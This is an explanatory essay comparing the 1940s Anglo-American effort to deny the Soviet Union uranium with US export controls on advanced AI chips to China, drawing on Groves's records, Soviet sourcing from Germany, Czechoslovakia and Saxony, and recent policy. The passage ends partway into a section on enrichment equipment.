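# Denying uranium for the atomic bomb and denying chips for AI: how the two compare

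## How uranium becomes a bomb and silicon becomes AI computing power

In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to keep the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb by taking control of the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Since October 2022 the United States and some of its allies have tried to hold back Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting the sale of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Both are policies of denial, which keep a rival from getting an input it needs, whether by buying up the supply, restricting exports or destroying stocks. Denial works best at a chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the later stages.

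People on both sides of the debate over denying chips for AI cite the uranium case. How good a guide it is depends on how a bomb and an AI model are made, especially which step is hardest.

### From ore to a bomb

Uranium occurs in rock all over the world, mostly in traces. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* puts two-thirds of the known supply in five countries: Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Namibia and Russia. Much uranium mining resembles the mining of other metals, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials*, though miners now extract more than half of uranium by pumping a solution through the ore underground and back to the surface. Whether a deposit is worth mining depends largely on its ore grade, the share of uranium in the mined rock by weight, which can be tiny. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that uranium oxide made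 up between 0.14 and 4.52 per cent of the ore at Tiuia-Muiun in present-day Kyrgyzstan, the Russian Empire's first mine for radioactive minerals. Processing turns the ore into a concentrate of uranium oxide, or "yellowcake".

Yellowcake cannot be used as an explosive. Natural uranium is a mix of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Only uranium-235, about 7 of every 1,000 atoms, can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. A state can turn yellowcake into bomb material in two ways.

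The first is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. A plant converts the oxide to a gas and separates the lighter molecules from the heavier ones, nowadays usually in fast-spinning centrifuges. DIIS's *What is the Nuclear Fuel Cycle?* puts the usual minimum for a weapon at 20 per cent uranium-235, and weapon-grade material usually above 90 per cent. Most of the work comes early. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of those 7, it has to remove about 825 of the others to reach 4 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel, and only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. This is why a country that can enrich uranium is often, as CFR Education notes, only months away from enough material for a weapon. The plant then turns the enriched gas into metal for the bomb's core.

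The second route uses a reactor. A refinery makes the oxide into fuel (uranium metal, in the early reactors), and neutrons inside the reactor turn some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also sustain a chain reaction. A chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel. A state that takes this route can skip enrichment but still needs uranium. Ore was an appealing target in the 1940s because both routes started with it.

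### From silicon to a trained model

The chip chain also starts with a common material, quartz. Manufacturers purify it, melt it and form it into cylinders of very pure silicon, which they slice into thin discs called wafers (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Meanwhile, a firm such as Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs the circuit. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The design then goes to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others. The most important is TSMC, in Taiwan.

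The foundry lays a thin film of material on the wafer and covers it with a light-sensitive coating. It then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, changing the coating wherever the light lands. This step, lithography, limits how small the transistors (the chip's electronic switches) can be. Chemicals or gases then etch away the exposed pattern, and a beam of ions adjusts how parts of the silicon conduct. The foundry repeats this cycle for dozens of layers. The whole process takes thousands of steps and can last more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an account from ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines.

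So many steps leave very little room for error. If a process had 1,000 steps and each one ruined just one chip in 1,000, only about 37 per cent of the chips would work. Engineers call this share the yield, and a factory with a poor yield can make advanced chips, but not many of them.

Two kinds of lithography come up often in the argument over China. Immersion DUV uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), focused through a film of water. EUV uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines.

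A finished processor still needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. In the packaging stage, TSMC mounts Nvidia's H100 processor alongside six stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory. The result is an AI chip, built for training and running large AI models. Assemblers put the chips into servers, and thousands of them go into a data centre, where they supply the computing power, or compute, for this work. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its output is good. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 chips, and reportedly used 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023. By the time Grunewald and Phenicie wrote, OpenAI was planning a supercomputer with 400,000.

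The chains differ at the end. A bomb uses up its uranium, while a chip can train one model after another for years, and its user can be in another country. The trained model is a file, and once a developer publishes its parameters, making it an "open-weight" model, anyone can download it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is otherwise fairly favorable to the analogy between enriching uranium and training AI, acknowledges that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to this.

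The two efforts also differ in the stage of production they target. In the 1940s, the Americans and British tried to control the supply of uranium ore. The counterpart of that ore in chipmaking is quartz, and nobody proposes to control its supply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium, which is the product of the difficult step rather than the raw material.

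### Four ways to deny an input

In the 1940s, the main way to deny others uranium was to buy up the supply. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December 1945, record much ordinary commercial bargaining. The African Metals Corporation, which sold uranium to the Americans and British, wanted a clause tying the price to gold. American law forbade this, so the United States agreed to pay a 15 per cent premium on its share. The buyers also wanted the best ore mined early, before anyone else could get it, and hoped to exhaust the Belgian Congo's deposits within ten years.

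Export restriction is now the main method, but it isn't new. The same minutes record full control over exports of monazite, a sand containing thorium (another possible nuclear fuel), from the Indian state of Travancore. The chip controls date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, with a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned factories above a certain level of sophistication. They also cover some goods that foreign firms make outside the United States; otherwise they would miss much of the supply chain. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the policy as working backwards through the chain, from chips to the tools that make them and then to the tools' components.

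Chip controls can also withhold services, which is easier to overlook and has no equivalent for uranium ore. The 2022 US rules stop Americans from supporting advanced chip production at certain Chinese factories without a licence, so a machine already delivered may lose the engineers who maintain it. Computing power is also sold as a service, and a Chinese company that may not buy a leading Nvidia chip has been able to rent time on one abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes this gap.

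The last method is to destroy or remove existing stocks. At the end of the war in Europe, an American mission tried to find nuclear scientists and uranium in Germany before Soviet forces could take them. The chip controls have so far included nothing similar.

A government that buys up ore spends its own money and leaves the seller reasonably content. Restricting exports requires little government spending, but the country's own firms and its allies' firms lose customers and can be expected to complain.

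### What governments did

The United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust under an agreement that State Department files date to 13 June 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, chaired it. In 1945 Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their uranium and thorium out of Soviet hands, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In December 1945 the Combined Policy Committee, to which the Trust reported, reaffirmed that the goal was exclusive control of raw materials. The Soviet Union opened mines at home, took ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

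The US Commerce Department announced the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. It issued two more rules in 2023 and revised the technical specifications in 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. The Netherlands moved in June 2023 to restrict more of ASML's sales, and the United States added further measures on 2 December 2024, including a ban on selling China high-bandwidth memory. Policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department then eased its licence reviews on 14 January 2026, according to Global Trade Alert. A rule on overseas access to compute tightened policy again and has been in force since 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.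 Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026) explains that the rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. In early December Congress was close to barring sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

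### Two readings of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 can be read as a sign that a determined China will get round the denial of chips, as the Soviet Union got round the denial of uranium. CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, offers a longer record than the Trust's five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and rates China a more adept target. Lewis, in *H200*, argues that American export controls have often backfired because officials underestimated what other countries could develop. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, adds that controls push Chinese firms towards Chinese suppliers, and so help to build the rival that Washington fears.

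The opposite reading is that ore was a poor target for controls. Uranium is "quite abundant", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A state short of good ore can prospect for more, hire more miners and pay more to use lower-grade ore, whereas a state short of EUV machines has to reproduce a product that only ASML has mastered. Each machine costs about $250 million, and ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, according to a December 2025 Reuters report copied on SemiWiki. The hardest step in making chips is also the one with the fewest suppliers, which was never true of uranium mining.

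This second reading seems right about ore, but by 1948 Groves was no longer relying on ore alone. He told the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the "precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to the American achievement, as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Soviet Union tested a bomb a year later. People now make nearly the same argument about China and EUV. China's leading foundry, SMIC, makes small numbers of near-frontier chips without EUV, using immersion DUV, although AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) puts the cost of its process at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

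Whether SMIC's chips count as getting round the controls depends on what the controls are for. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. The article uses this difference to argue against the nuclear analogy, and it calls the present dominance of a few chip firms temporary. But the difference also means that denying chips can partly succeed. A handful of bombs was enough to make the Soviet Union a nuclear power, but China may be meaningfully behind its rival for as long as it has fewer and costlier chips.

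### Six tests

The comparison between denying uranium and denying chips has to be tested on six separate points, because a general resemblance can't establish either reading. It may well hold on some points and fail on others.

The number of sources is the simplest factor. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter to the Secretary of War, wrote that the Trust's countries accounted for 97 per cent of the uranium then being produced, but he saw "no possibility" of complete control over the world's resources. EUV machines have only one source. The difficulty of self-supply is a separate factor, because a state cut off from the best sources may manage with poor ones. By Mellor's account, the Soviet Union did not find a rich and secure deposit of its own until 1963, 14 years after it had tested a bomb.

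Leakage means the smuggled goods, diverted shipments and rented access that get past the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. How much leakage a policy can tolerate depends on how much the target needs. Groves's survey took 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the smallest practicable working stock for an atomic project. AI has no comparable threshold, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but notes that they did not stop the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive open-weight models.

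Cohesion means that the suppliers stay together. In December 1945 Groves was already warning of a trend towards nationalising uranium. The chip controls depend on Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms, and on an American policy that reversed direction twice in about a year. The last factor is foresight, because a government that misjudges how long denial will last may waste the time it gains. According to Houghton, American officials and scientists broadly agreed that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, an estimate that proved almost four years too late.

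## The attempt to control the world's uranium, and where Soviet uranium came from

The United States began buying Congolese uranium in September 1942, almost two years before the Trust existed, and the first ore was already in New York. Edgar Sengier ran Union Minière, the Belgian company that owned the Shinkolobwe mine. He feared that Germany would seize the Congo, and in late 1940 he shipped about 1,140 tons of ore across the Atlantic. It sat in steel drums in a Staten Island warehouse until Kenneth Nichols, an officer of the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), visited Sengier's office on 18 September 1942. Nichols wrote their eight-sentence agreement on a legal pad. The United States would buy the ore on Staten Island and have first claim on another 2,700 tons in the Congo. Five days later they settled on a price of $1.60 a pound, including 60 cents for refining.

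Shinkolobwe's ore was by far the richest known. It contained 65 per cent or more uranium oxide, when 0.03 per cent was considered good at most mines, and even the rock that Union Minière had discarded contained up to 20 per cent. Before the discovery of nuclear fission there was little demand for uranium. The ceramics industry used about 140 tons of uranium oxide a year as a colouring. By 1937 the company had thirty years' supply in stock, so it closed the mine.

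### How the Trust worked

The Trust had to secure ore for American and British bombs as well as keep uranium from the Soviet Union. To find out where the world's uranium was, Groves launched a secret survey, code-named the Murray Hill Area Project. Its staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages. He also sent geologists abroad, and the project compiled information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account. Between 1944 and the end of 1947 he deposited $37.5 million for the Trust, about 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's total cost.

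The most important purchase was in the Congo. The Shinkolobwe mine had flooded by 1943. Sengier estimated that reopening it would take 18 to 20 months but could yield another 9,100 tons of ore, at least half of it uranium oxide. Britain led the negotiations because British shareholders owned 30 per cent of Union Minière and the Belgian government was in exile in London. The parties signed a contract for the first 1,560 tons in September 1944, and the wider agreement with Belgium ran for ten years. Pumping out the mine and diverting electricity to it cost only about $550,000.

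Canada, the second-largest foreign source, used a different method. Its government secretly bought shares in Eldorado, the company that mined uranium at Great Bear Lake near the Arctic Circle, and nationalised it in January 1944. With the mine owned by an allied government, nobody could outbid the Americans for its output.

Contracts could not secure ore that was already in enemy hands. When Germany overran Belgium in May 1940, about 3,200 tons of uranium compounds were still there. Alsos, the American mission that searched Germany for uranium, was responsible for recovering such stocks. According to Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, Charles Hambro, one of the Trust's British trustees, supervised the shipping of uranium from Germany to America. American records list the captured European material under "miscellaneous sources", which supplied 7.3 per cent of the Manhattan Project's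 uranium, so the captured material came to at most about 660 tons of oxide.

The Manhattan Project set out in 1942 to get about 1,500 tons of uranium oxide. By the end of 1946 it had about 9,100 tons, of which 68 per cent came from the Congo, 13 per cent from the Colorado Plateau in the western United States and 11 per cent from Canada. The raw materials cost $27.6 million, less than half of what the project spent on refining them. The effort succeeded in supplying the American programme, but keeping uranium from the Soviet Union was harder.

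### Groves's letter of 3 December 1945

Three of the ten points in Groves's letter to the Secretary of War give the Trust countries' share of the world's uranium. That share depends heavily on which uranium one counts.

| Uranium counted | Trust countries' share | Where the rest was |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits that could be developed early on a commercial basis | 60%, all in South Africa | Sweden |
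| Large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35%, in the United States and India | Soviet Union and Argentina |

The more a state was willing to pay for uranium, the smaller the share of it the Trust controlled. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first measures output and the other two measure deposits, and Groves called them "rough approximations", but the direction is clear. An ordinary company that wanted uranium in 1945 would have had to deal with the Trust, whereas a government that didn't care about cost could look for ore where the Trust had no control.

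Groves saw this and named the Soviet Union as the most likely challenger, with Sweden a possible second. But he thought Soviet ore was far inferior to the Trust's and probably out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He evidently meant this as reassurance, but for the next several years the Soviet Union largely did disregard those costs.

He was confident partly because other countries lacked industry. He considered new discoveries quite likely in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa (now Angola), but did not expect those places to have the factories to exploit them in the foreseeable future. Argentina and Brazil might catch up in ten years or more, though he thought this improbable too. So the Trust didn't need to control deposits in countries that couldn't use them, but the Soviet Union was obviously not one of those countries.

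All of these judgements rested on Groves's minimum working stock of 100 tons. The fuel loads of the first Soviet reactors would show that this figure was sensible, but a single overlooked stockpile could meet it. The Trust countries' share of thorium was about 65 per cent, so they could not completely control that either.

The letter does not mention Germany or Czechoslovakia, the two countries that would supply most of the Soviet Union's early ore, although the survey had covered more than fifty countries. A Soviet search team had been looking for uranium in Saxony, in the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, since 14 September. On 23 November, ten days before Groves wrote the letter, the Soviet Union signed a secret treaty to buy Czechoslovakia's entire uranium output.

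Groves wanted his conclusions kept secret even from American citizens, who might try to profit from them. Stalin already knew some of what the Trust was doing. Donald Maclean, a senior diplomat at the British Embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, was a Soviet agent, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History recounts.

### Why poor ore is so plentiful

Geology explains Groves's falling percentages. Uranium reacts readily with other elements and dissolves easily, so it occurs in many kinds of rock. McKelvey, Page and colleagues (1951) wrote in *Domestic Resources of Uranium and Thorium*, a confidential survey for the US Geological Survey, that few if any elements are concentrated under more varied conditions. Veins in old volcanic and granite regions hold most of the very rich ore. Sandstones hold medium-grade ore, and black shales and phosphate rock hold enormous amounts of uranium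 at very low concentrations.

McKelvey and colleagues put the known United States reserves in ore with more than 0.1 per cent uranium at 2,800 short tons, leaving out several recently found deposits. They put the known reserves in poorer rock, down to 0.008 per cent, at about 1.5 million short tons, more than 500 times as much. They expected the United States to go on importing most of its uranium for as long as it used only the richer ore, but thought the poorer rock could support large-scale production in an emergency.

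Deffeyes and MacGregor later estimated the relationship for the whole world in *World uranium resources*. They assumed that the amounts of uranium in the earth's crust, sorted by grade on a logarithmic scale, form a bell-shaped curve. Most of the uranium is near the middle, in ordinary rock. Mines work the thin tail at the rich end, where there is more uranium at each lower grade. They compared this curve with the record of what miners had found, and concluded that one curve could describe both the crust and the miners' finds. In the range of grades that matters for mining, each tenfold fall in grade multiplies the amount of recoverable uranium by about 300.

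The amount of uranium *q* available at grade *g* is proportional to *g*^(−α), where α is the logarithm of 300 to base 10, or about 2.5. Halving the acceptable grade therefore multiplies the available uranium by between five and six. The paper describes this estimate as approximate and gives no rigorous statistical reason for uranium to follow such a curve. The American reserves fit it tolerably well, though, and even a multiple of 50 instead of 300 would be a serious problem for anyone trying to corner the supply. The relationship describes the crust as a whole, so a small country could still have little uranium, but the Soviet Union was the largest country in the world, and in 1945 its geologists had properly explored very little of it for uranium.

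A state that turns to poorer ore has to mine more of it. The ore needed is the weight of uranium wanted divided by the ore's grade. The amounts below are for Groves's working stock of 100 tons, assuming that all of it is uranium and that none is lost in processing.

| Uranium in the ore | Ore needed for 100 tons of uranium | Comparable ore |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 154 tons | Slightly richer than typical Shinkolobwe ore |
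| 1% | 10,000 tons | Within the range found in Soviet Central Asia |
| 0.1% | 100,000 tons | Average vein in the mountains of Saxony |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 tons | American phosphate rock, roughly |

The grade usually given for Shinkolobwe ore, 65 per cent, is its content of uranium oxide, which is about 85 per cent uranium. Ore of that grade is therefore about 55 per cent uranium, and 100 tons of uranium would require about 180 tons of it, a few railway wagons' worth. Getting the same amount from ore containing 0.1 per cent uranium would mean digging, hauling and crushing more than 500 times as much.

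So a state willing to dig ten times as much rock per ton of uranium has perhaps 300 times as much uranium to look for. The Trust had bought up the world's cheapest uranium, which was a small part of the total. The World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium* explains that what counts as ore depends on the price, and that granite and even seawater could become sources if uranium were expensive enough.

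### Soviet uranium before 1945

The Soviet Union had almost no uranium at the start of the nuclear age, but the Trust did not cause the shortage. At the end of 1940, Soviet scientists had about 1.5 tons, according to Mellor. Nearly all the country's known deposits lay in and around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia. Taboshar, in present-day Tajikistan, had been known since 1927 and was the richest, but even its ore was poor. Extracting uranium cost about ten times as much as extracting any other metal.

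Soviet planners saw no reason to pay that much. The state would not pay for more uranium until scientists found a practical use for it, but they needed uranium to find one. Three scientists, Vladimir Vernadsky, Vitaly Khlopin and Alexander Fersman, appealed to the government in 1940 for a stockpile, and limited their prospecting plans to Central Asia because that seemed the safest choice. In 1941 the authorities downgraded the Taboshar mine. Then Germany invaded, and work on uranium stopped.

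One wartime source of Soviet uranium was the United States. In January 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered more than 450 pounds of uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies. American officials at first refused, but Groves had the order approved. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), he thought a refusal would suggest to the Soviet government that uranium mattered to the Americans, and he hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union received about 10 kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of compounds, too little to make much difference. The episode shows that it is difficult to deny a material in secret, because refusing to sell it reveals its importance.

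After the Soviet bomb project began in earnest in late 1942, the State Defence Committee, the body through which Stalin ran the war, ordered the reopening of the Taboshar mine and a large search for new deposits in 1943 and 1944. The search found none. In late 1944 the government handed the mines to the secret police, the NKVD, which replaced ordinary miners with prisoners from its labour camps. According to Mellor, the NKVD had only 430 tons of ore available by the spring of 1945. At the grades recorded for the older Central Asian mine at Tiuia-Muiun, that much ore would have held between half a ton and 20 tons of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reported in May 1945 that his laboratory had seven tons of oxide.

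Central Asia eventually became an important source. In 1945 the Soviet government set up a mining and processing enterprise at Leninabad in Tajikistan. It was the first in the country to make yellowcake, and it contributed to the first bomb. By 1953 it was processing up to a million tons of ore a year. If that ore averaged 0.1 per cent uranium, it would have yielded at most 1,000 tons of uranium that year. But the deposits were remote, and roads, housing and mills took years to build. For the first few years most of the Soviet Union's ore came from central Europe.

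### The ore captured in Germany

The quickest source of uranium was an existing stockpile, so on 3 May 1945 a group of Soviet physicists dressed as NKVD colonels flew to Berlin to look for uranium, equipment and German atomic scientists. A smaller party in Vienna had already collected about 340 kilograms of uranium metal. At Oranienburg, north of Berlin, another group found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at an Auer company plant, even though American aircraft had bombed it heavily.

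Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, did not know about the Oranienburg find and searched on their own. Oleynikov tells the story from an account that became public in 1996. At a Berlin factory that had made gas masks, a bookkeeper pointed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of the material, but not where. They found out who ran the company's Belgian office and had Soviet military counterintelligence arrest him. He refused to tell the physicists where the uranium was, but after a night of interrogation he named a town, Neustadt.

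Germany had about 20 towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine without success. At the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe, they searched a leather tannery and saw only barrels of lead. The chief engineer then mentioned that another firm had left goods next to the lead, and those barrels held the uranium. The Soviet Union shipped more than 100 tons of oxide from there to Moscow. Some of the uranium it captured in Germany probably came from the Congo, since the Germans had acquired Congolese ore. If so, part of the supply that Groves had worked hardest to secure reached the Soviet Union through Belgium and Germany.

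Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, over 40 times his May stock. The Soviet Union's first research reactor, which started up in December 1946, held 46 tons of uranium, and its first plutonium-producing reactor, built in the Urals in 1948, took an initial load of 150 tons. Three hundred tons of oxide contains about 250 tons of uranium, more than enough to fill both reactors. According to Oleynikov, German material continued to dominate the fuel of Soviet reactors for some time afterward.

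The Western Allies had also searched for German uranium and taken much of it away, but they missed one warehouse. This mattered because the Soviet Union needed so little uranium at that stage. Even controlling 97 per cent of a year's output may not stop a rival who finds a few hundred tons in storage.

### The mines at Jáchymov and in Saxony

The great powers knew three uranium sources well, and Groves controlled two of them, in the Congo and Canada. The third was Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, whose ore Marie and Pierre Curie had used to discover radium. Before the war its mines produced only 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year. The Red Army occupied them in August 1945, soon after the bombing of Hiroshima.

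The secret treaty of 23 November made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at the cost of production plus a normal profit. Zeman notes that this closely resembled the agreement Britain and the United States had made with Belgium in September 1944. Stalin may well have learned of that agreement from his intelligence services and used it as a model. The Czechoslovak government refused a Soviet proposal for a joint company, but accepted a commission with two members from each country and a Soviet technical director. President Edvard Beneš objected only to selling the Soviet Union the whole output, and did not press the point. The treaty referred to ores containing radium and other radioactive elements, and never used the word uranium.

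The mines were chronically short of workers, partly because Czechoslovakia was expelling its German population, which had supplied many of the miners. The Soviet Union sent German prisoners of war, who by 1948 made up 3,563 of the 7,966 workers. Even so, in September 1947 a local Communist official reported that the mines had met only 60 per cent of their monthly plan. From March 1949 the Czechoslovak government sent its own convicts. In January 1950 it had 3,980 prisoners working at Jáchymov, about two-fifths of them political prisoners.

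Jáchymov was famous, but the larger deposits were a few miles away in Saxony, on the German side of the Erzgebirge, or Ore Mountains. According to Zeman, who calls Jáchymov a decoy of sorts, nobody knew this in August 1945. The Saxon ore did not look promising. It averaged about 0.1 per cent uranium and lay in veins from a few centimetres to several metres across. The largest group of deposits, around Schneeberg and Schlema, eventually proved to hold about 96,000 tons of uranium, but it was spread through some 1,800 to 2,000 veins. With Shinkolobwe's ore on the market, a company that had to make a profit would have had little reason to mine these deposits.

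Soviet planners had several reasons to mine it anyway. Miners had dug for silver in these mountains since the Middle Ages, and their old shafts and tunnels gave immediate access to some of the uranium veins. The area was under Red Army occupation, and Zeman thinks the Soviet government preferred this to mining in Czechoslovakia, where it had a government to consult. Much of the cost also fell on others. The Soviet Union took over the Saxon mining companies in 1947 as war reparations and put them under a state company with a deliberately uninformative name, Wismut, which is German for bismuth.

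The mines delivered their first few tons in April 1946 and 17.2 tons of uranium in that whole year, according to Wismut's chronology. That was about a fifteenth of the uranium in the captured stock. The company then grew fast. It says that it had about 200,000 employees at its peak in 1950 and 1951, and that uranium from the Ore Mountains went into the first Soviet bomb. British occupation authorities put the workforce at 300,000, in a report that Time described. The British were on the other side in the early Cold War, and Wismut had better records, but both figures exceed the nearly 130,000 people whom the Manhattan Project employed at its peak.

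The low grade of the ore meant hardship for these workers. The head of the enterprise, Mikhail Maltsev, was a general who had run labour camps in the Soviet Union, and he brought their methods with him. In the first years his officials cut the food rations of miners who missed their quotas and sent workers accused of sabotage before military tribunals. Wismut's *The wild years* acknowledges the poor working conditions of that period and the complete disregard for the environment in a densely populated region. Dry drilling in badly ventilated tunnels would have filled the air with dust, and uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas. Company health records indicate that at least 20,000 miners suffered or died from lung disease. Mining just below the surface undermined the small town of Oberschlema so badly that the authorities had to demolish it.

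Later the company relied more on volunteers, attracted by higher wages and better conditions. By 1990, Saxony and neighbouring Thuringia had produced more than 200,000 tons of uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviet Union was already mining enough by 1948 for an industrial-scale nuclear programme. Groves had assumed that low-grade ore would take ten years or more to matter, but the Soviet Union needed only about three, with captured stocks covering the gap.

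### How much time the shortage cost

A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet programme. Zeman writes that it "choked" the project, and Mellor writes that it "stalled" progress in the first few years after the war, "but not for long". According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov's group had very little uranium during the war, but it also lacked working particle accelerators and did not yet have the status of a crash programme.

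Khariton recalled that Kurchatov believed the uranium found in Germany in May and June 1945 had saved the Soviet project a year. This seems to be the only estimate by a participant of the time saved. If he was right, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in about August 1950 without that uranium.

A rough calculation suggests that this is plausible. If the Soviet scientists had found nothing in Germany, by the end of 1946 they would have had the seven tons of oxide from May 1945, the first year's output from Saxony, and perhaps a year's output from Jáchymov at its pre-war rate. Together these contain between 36 and 40 tons of uranium, before losses. The first reactor needed 46 tons, and Central Asian ore might have closed that gap within months. But the production reactor needed another 150 tons, which would have meant waiting for the new mines to grow. These numbers fit a delay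 of about a year, or somewhat less.

Kurchatov's estimate that this uranium saved the Soviet Union a year is often taken as evidence that denial didn't work, since the Soviet Union got the ore. It is also the best evidence that denial could have worked a little better. By his estimate, Britain and the United States would have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year if they had reached the barrels first, a large gain for the effort of emptying a tannery warehouse and a half-ruined factory. The estimate doesn't measure the delay that the Trust actually caused.

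That delay is harder to estimate, because the Soviet Union would have been short of uranium in 1945 even if the Trust had never existed. Its government had neglected prospecting for two decades and had downgraded its best mine just before the German invasion. The project had low priority until the bombing of Hiroshima, after which Stalin demanded quick results and, by a decree of 20 August 1945, set up a new organisation to deliver them. Oleynikov describes the programme before that date as relatively dormant, so more ore in 1944 might have gone unused.

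From August 1945 on, the Trust probably did make a difference. One ton of Shinkolobwe ore yielded as much uranium as about 550 tons of average Saxon ore. If the Soviet government could have bought it on the open market, it would not have needed to open dozens of mines before it could fuel its reactors comfortably. But the programme was also held back by the work of purifying uranium and turning it into metal, which more ore would not have sped up. In the autumn of 1944 Soviet chemists had only just made their first kilogram of uranium metal. German specialists at a plant outside Moscow did not have a faster purification process ready until June 1946, and they got the idea from an official American account of the Manhattan Project, published in August 1945.

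The American programme gives a rough upper limit on how long the ore shortage delayed the Soviet bomb. The Americans, who had plenty of ore, took two years and ten months from Groves's appointment in September 1942 to the first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's decree in August 1945. If it could not have gone faster than the Americans, then everything that slowed it down, including the ruin left by the war, added about 14 months, and the ore shortage accounts for only part of that. This limit isn't firm. Soviet scientists had stolen designs and knew that a bomb was possible, so with enough uranium they might have beaten the American time. Still, a delay of several months to a year or so seems about right, and it is hard to support a much longer one. Washington was surprised in 1949 because of poor forecasting as well as the failure to control ore.

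The shortage may have limited the size of the Soviet arsenal for longer. Mellor argues that the Soviet Union could match the American nuclear arsenal in the 1970s only because of a Siberian deposit that it found in 1963 and began to mine on an industrial scale in 1968. That seems too strong as a claim about tonnage, since the German mines reached their highest annual output, 7,110 tons, in 1967. It is more convincing as a claim about security of supply, because the German and Czechoslovak mines were close to the border with the West, in countries where unrest was growing by the 1950s, and the Soviet government could not be sure of keeping them in a war.

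## Denying enrichment equipment instead of ore

No step in making a bomb matches an AI chip exactly, so the lesson of the uranium case depends largely on which step chips are compared to. If chips are like ore, a determined state will sooner or later find its own supply. Denial is more likely to work if they are like enriched uranium, which only a small group of states can produce even eighty years after the first bomb.

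An article in AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input like enriched uranium. It judges inputs by excludability, the extent to which anyone can restrict access to a resource. Plutonium and enriched uranium are excludable because both are hard to get. The article describes computing power as AI's closest equivalent but argues that it doesn't qualify, since smugglers have moved many Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. It also contrasts technical knowledge, which people can copy forever, with nuclear technology, which depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials".

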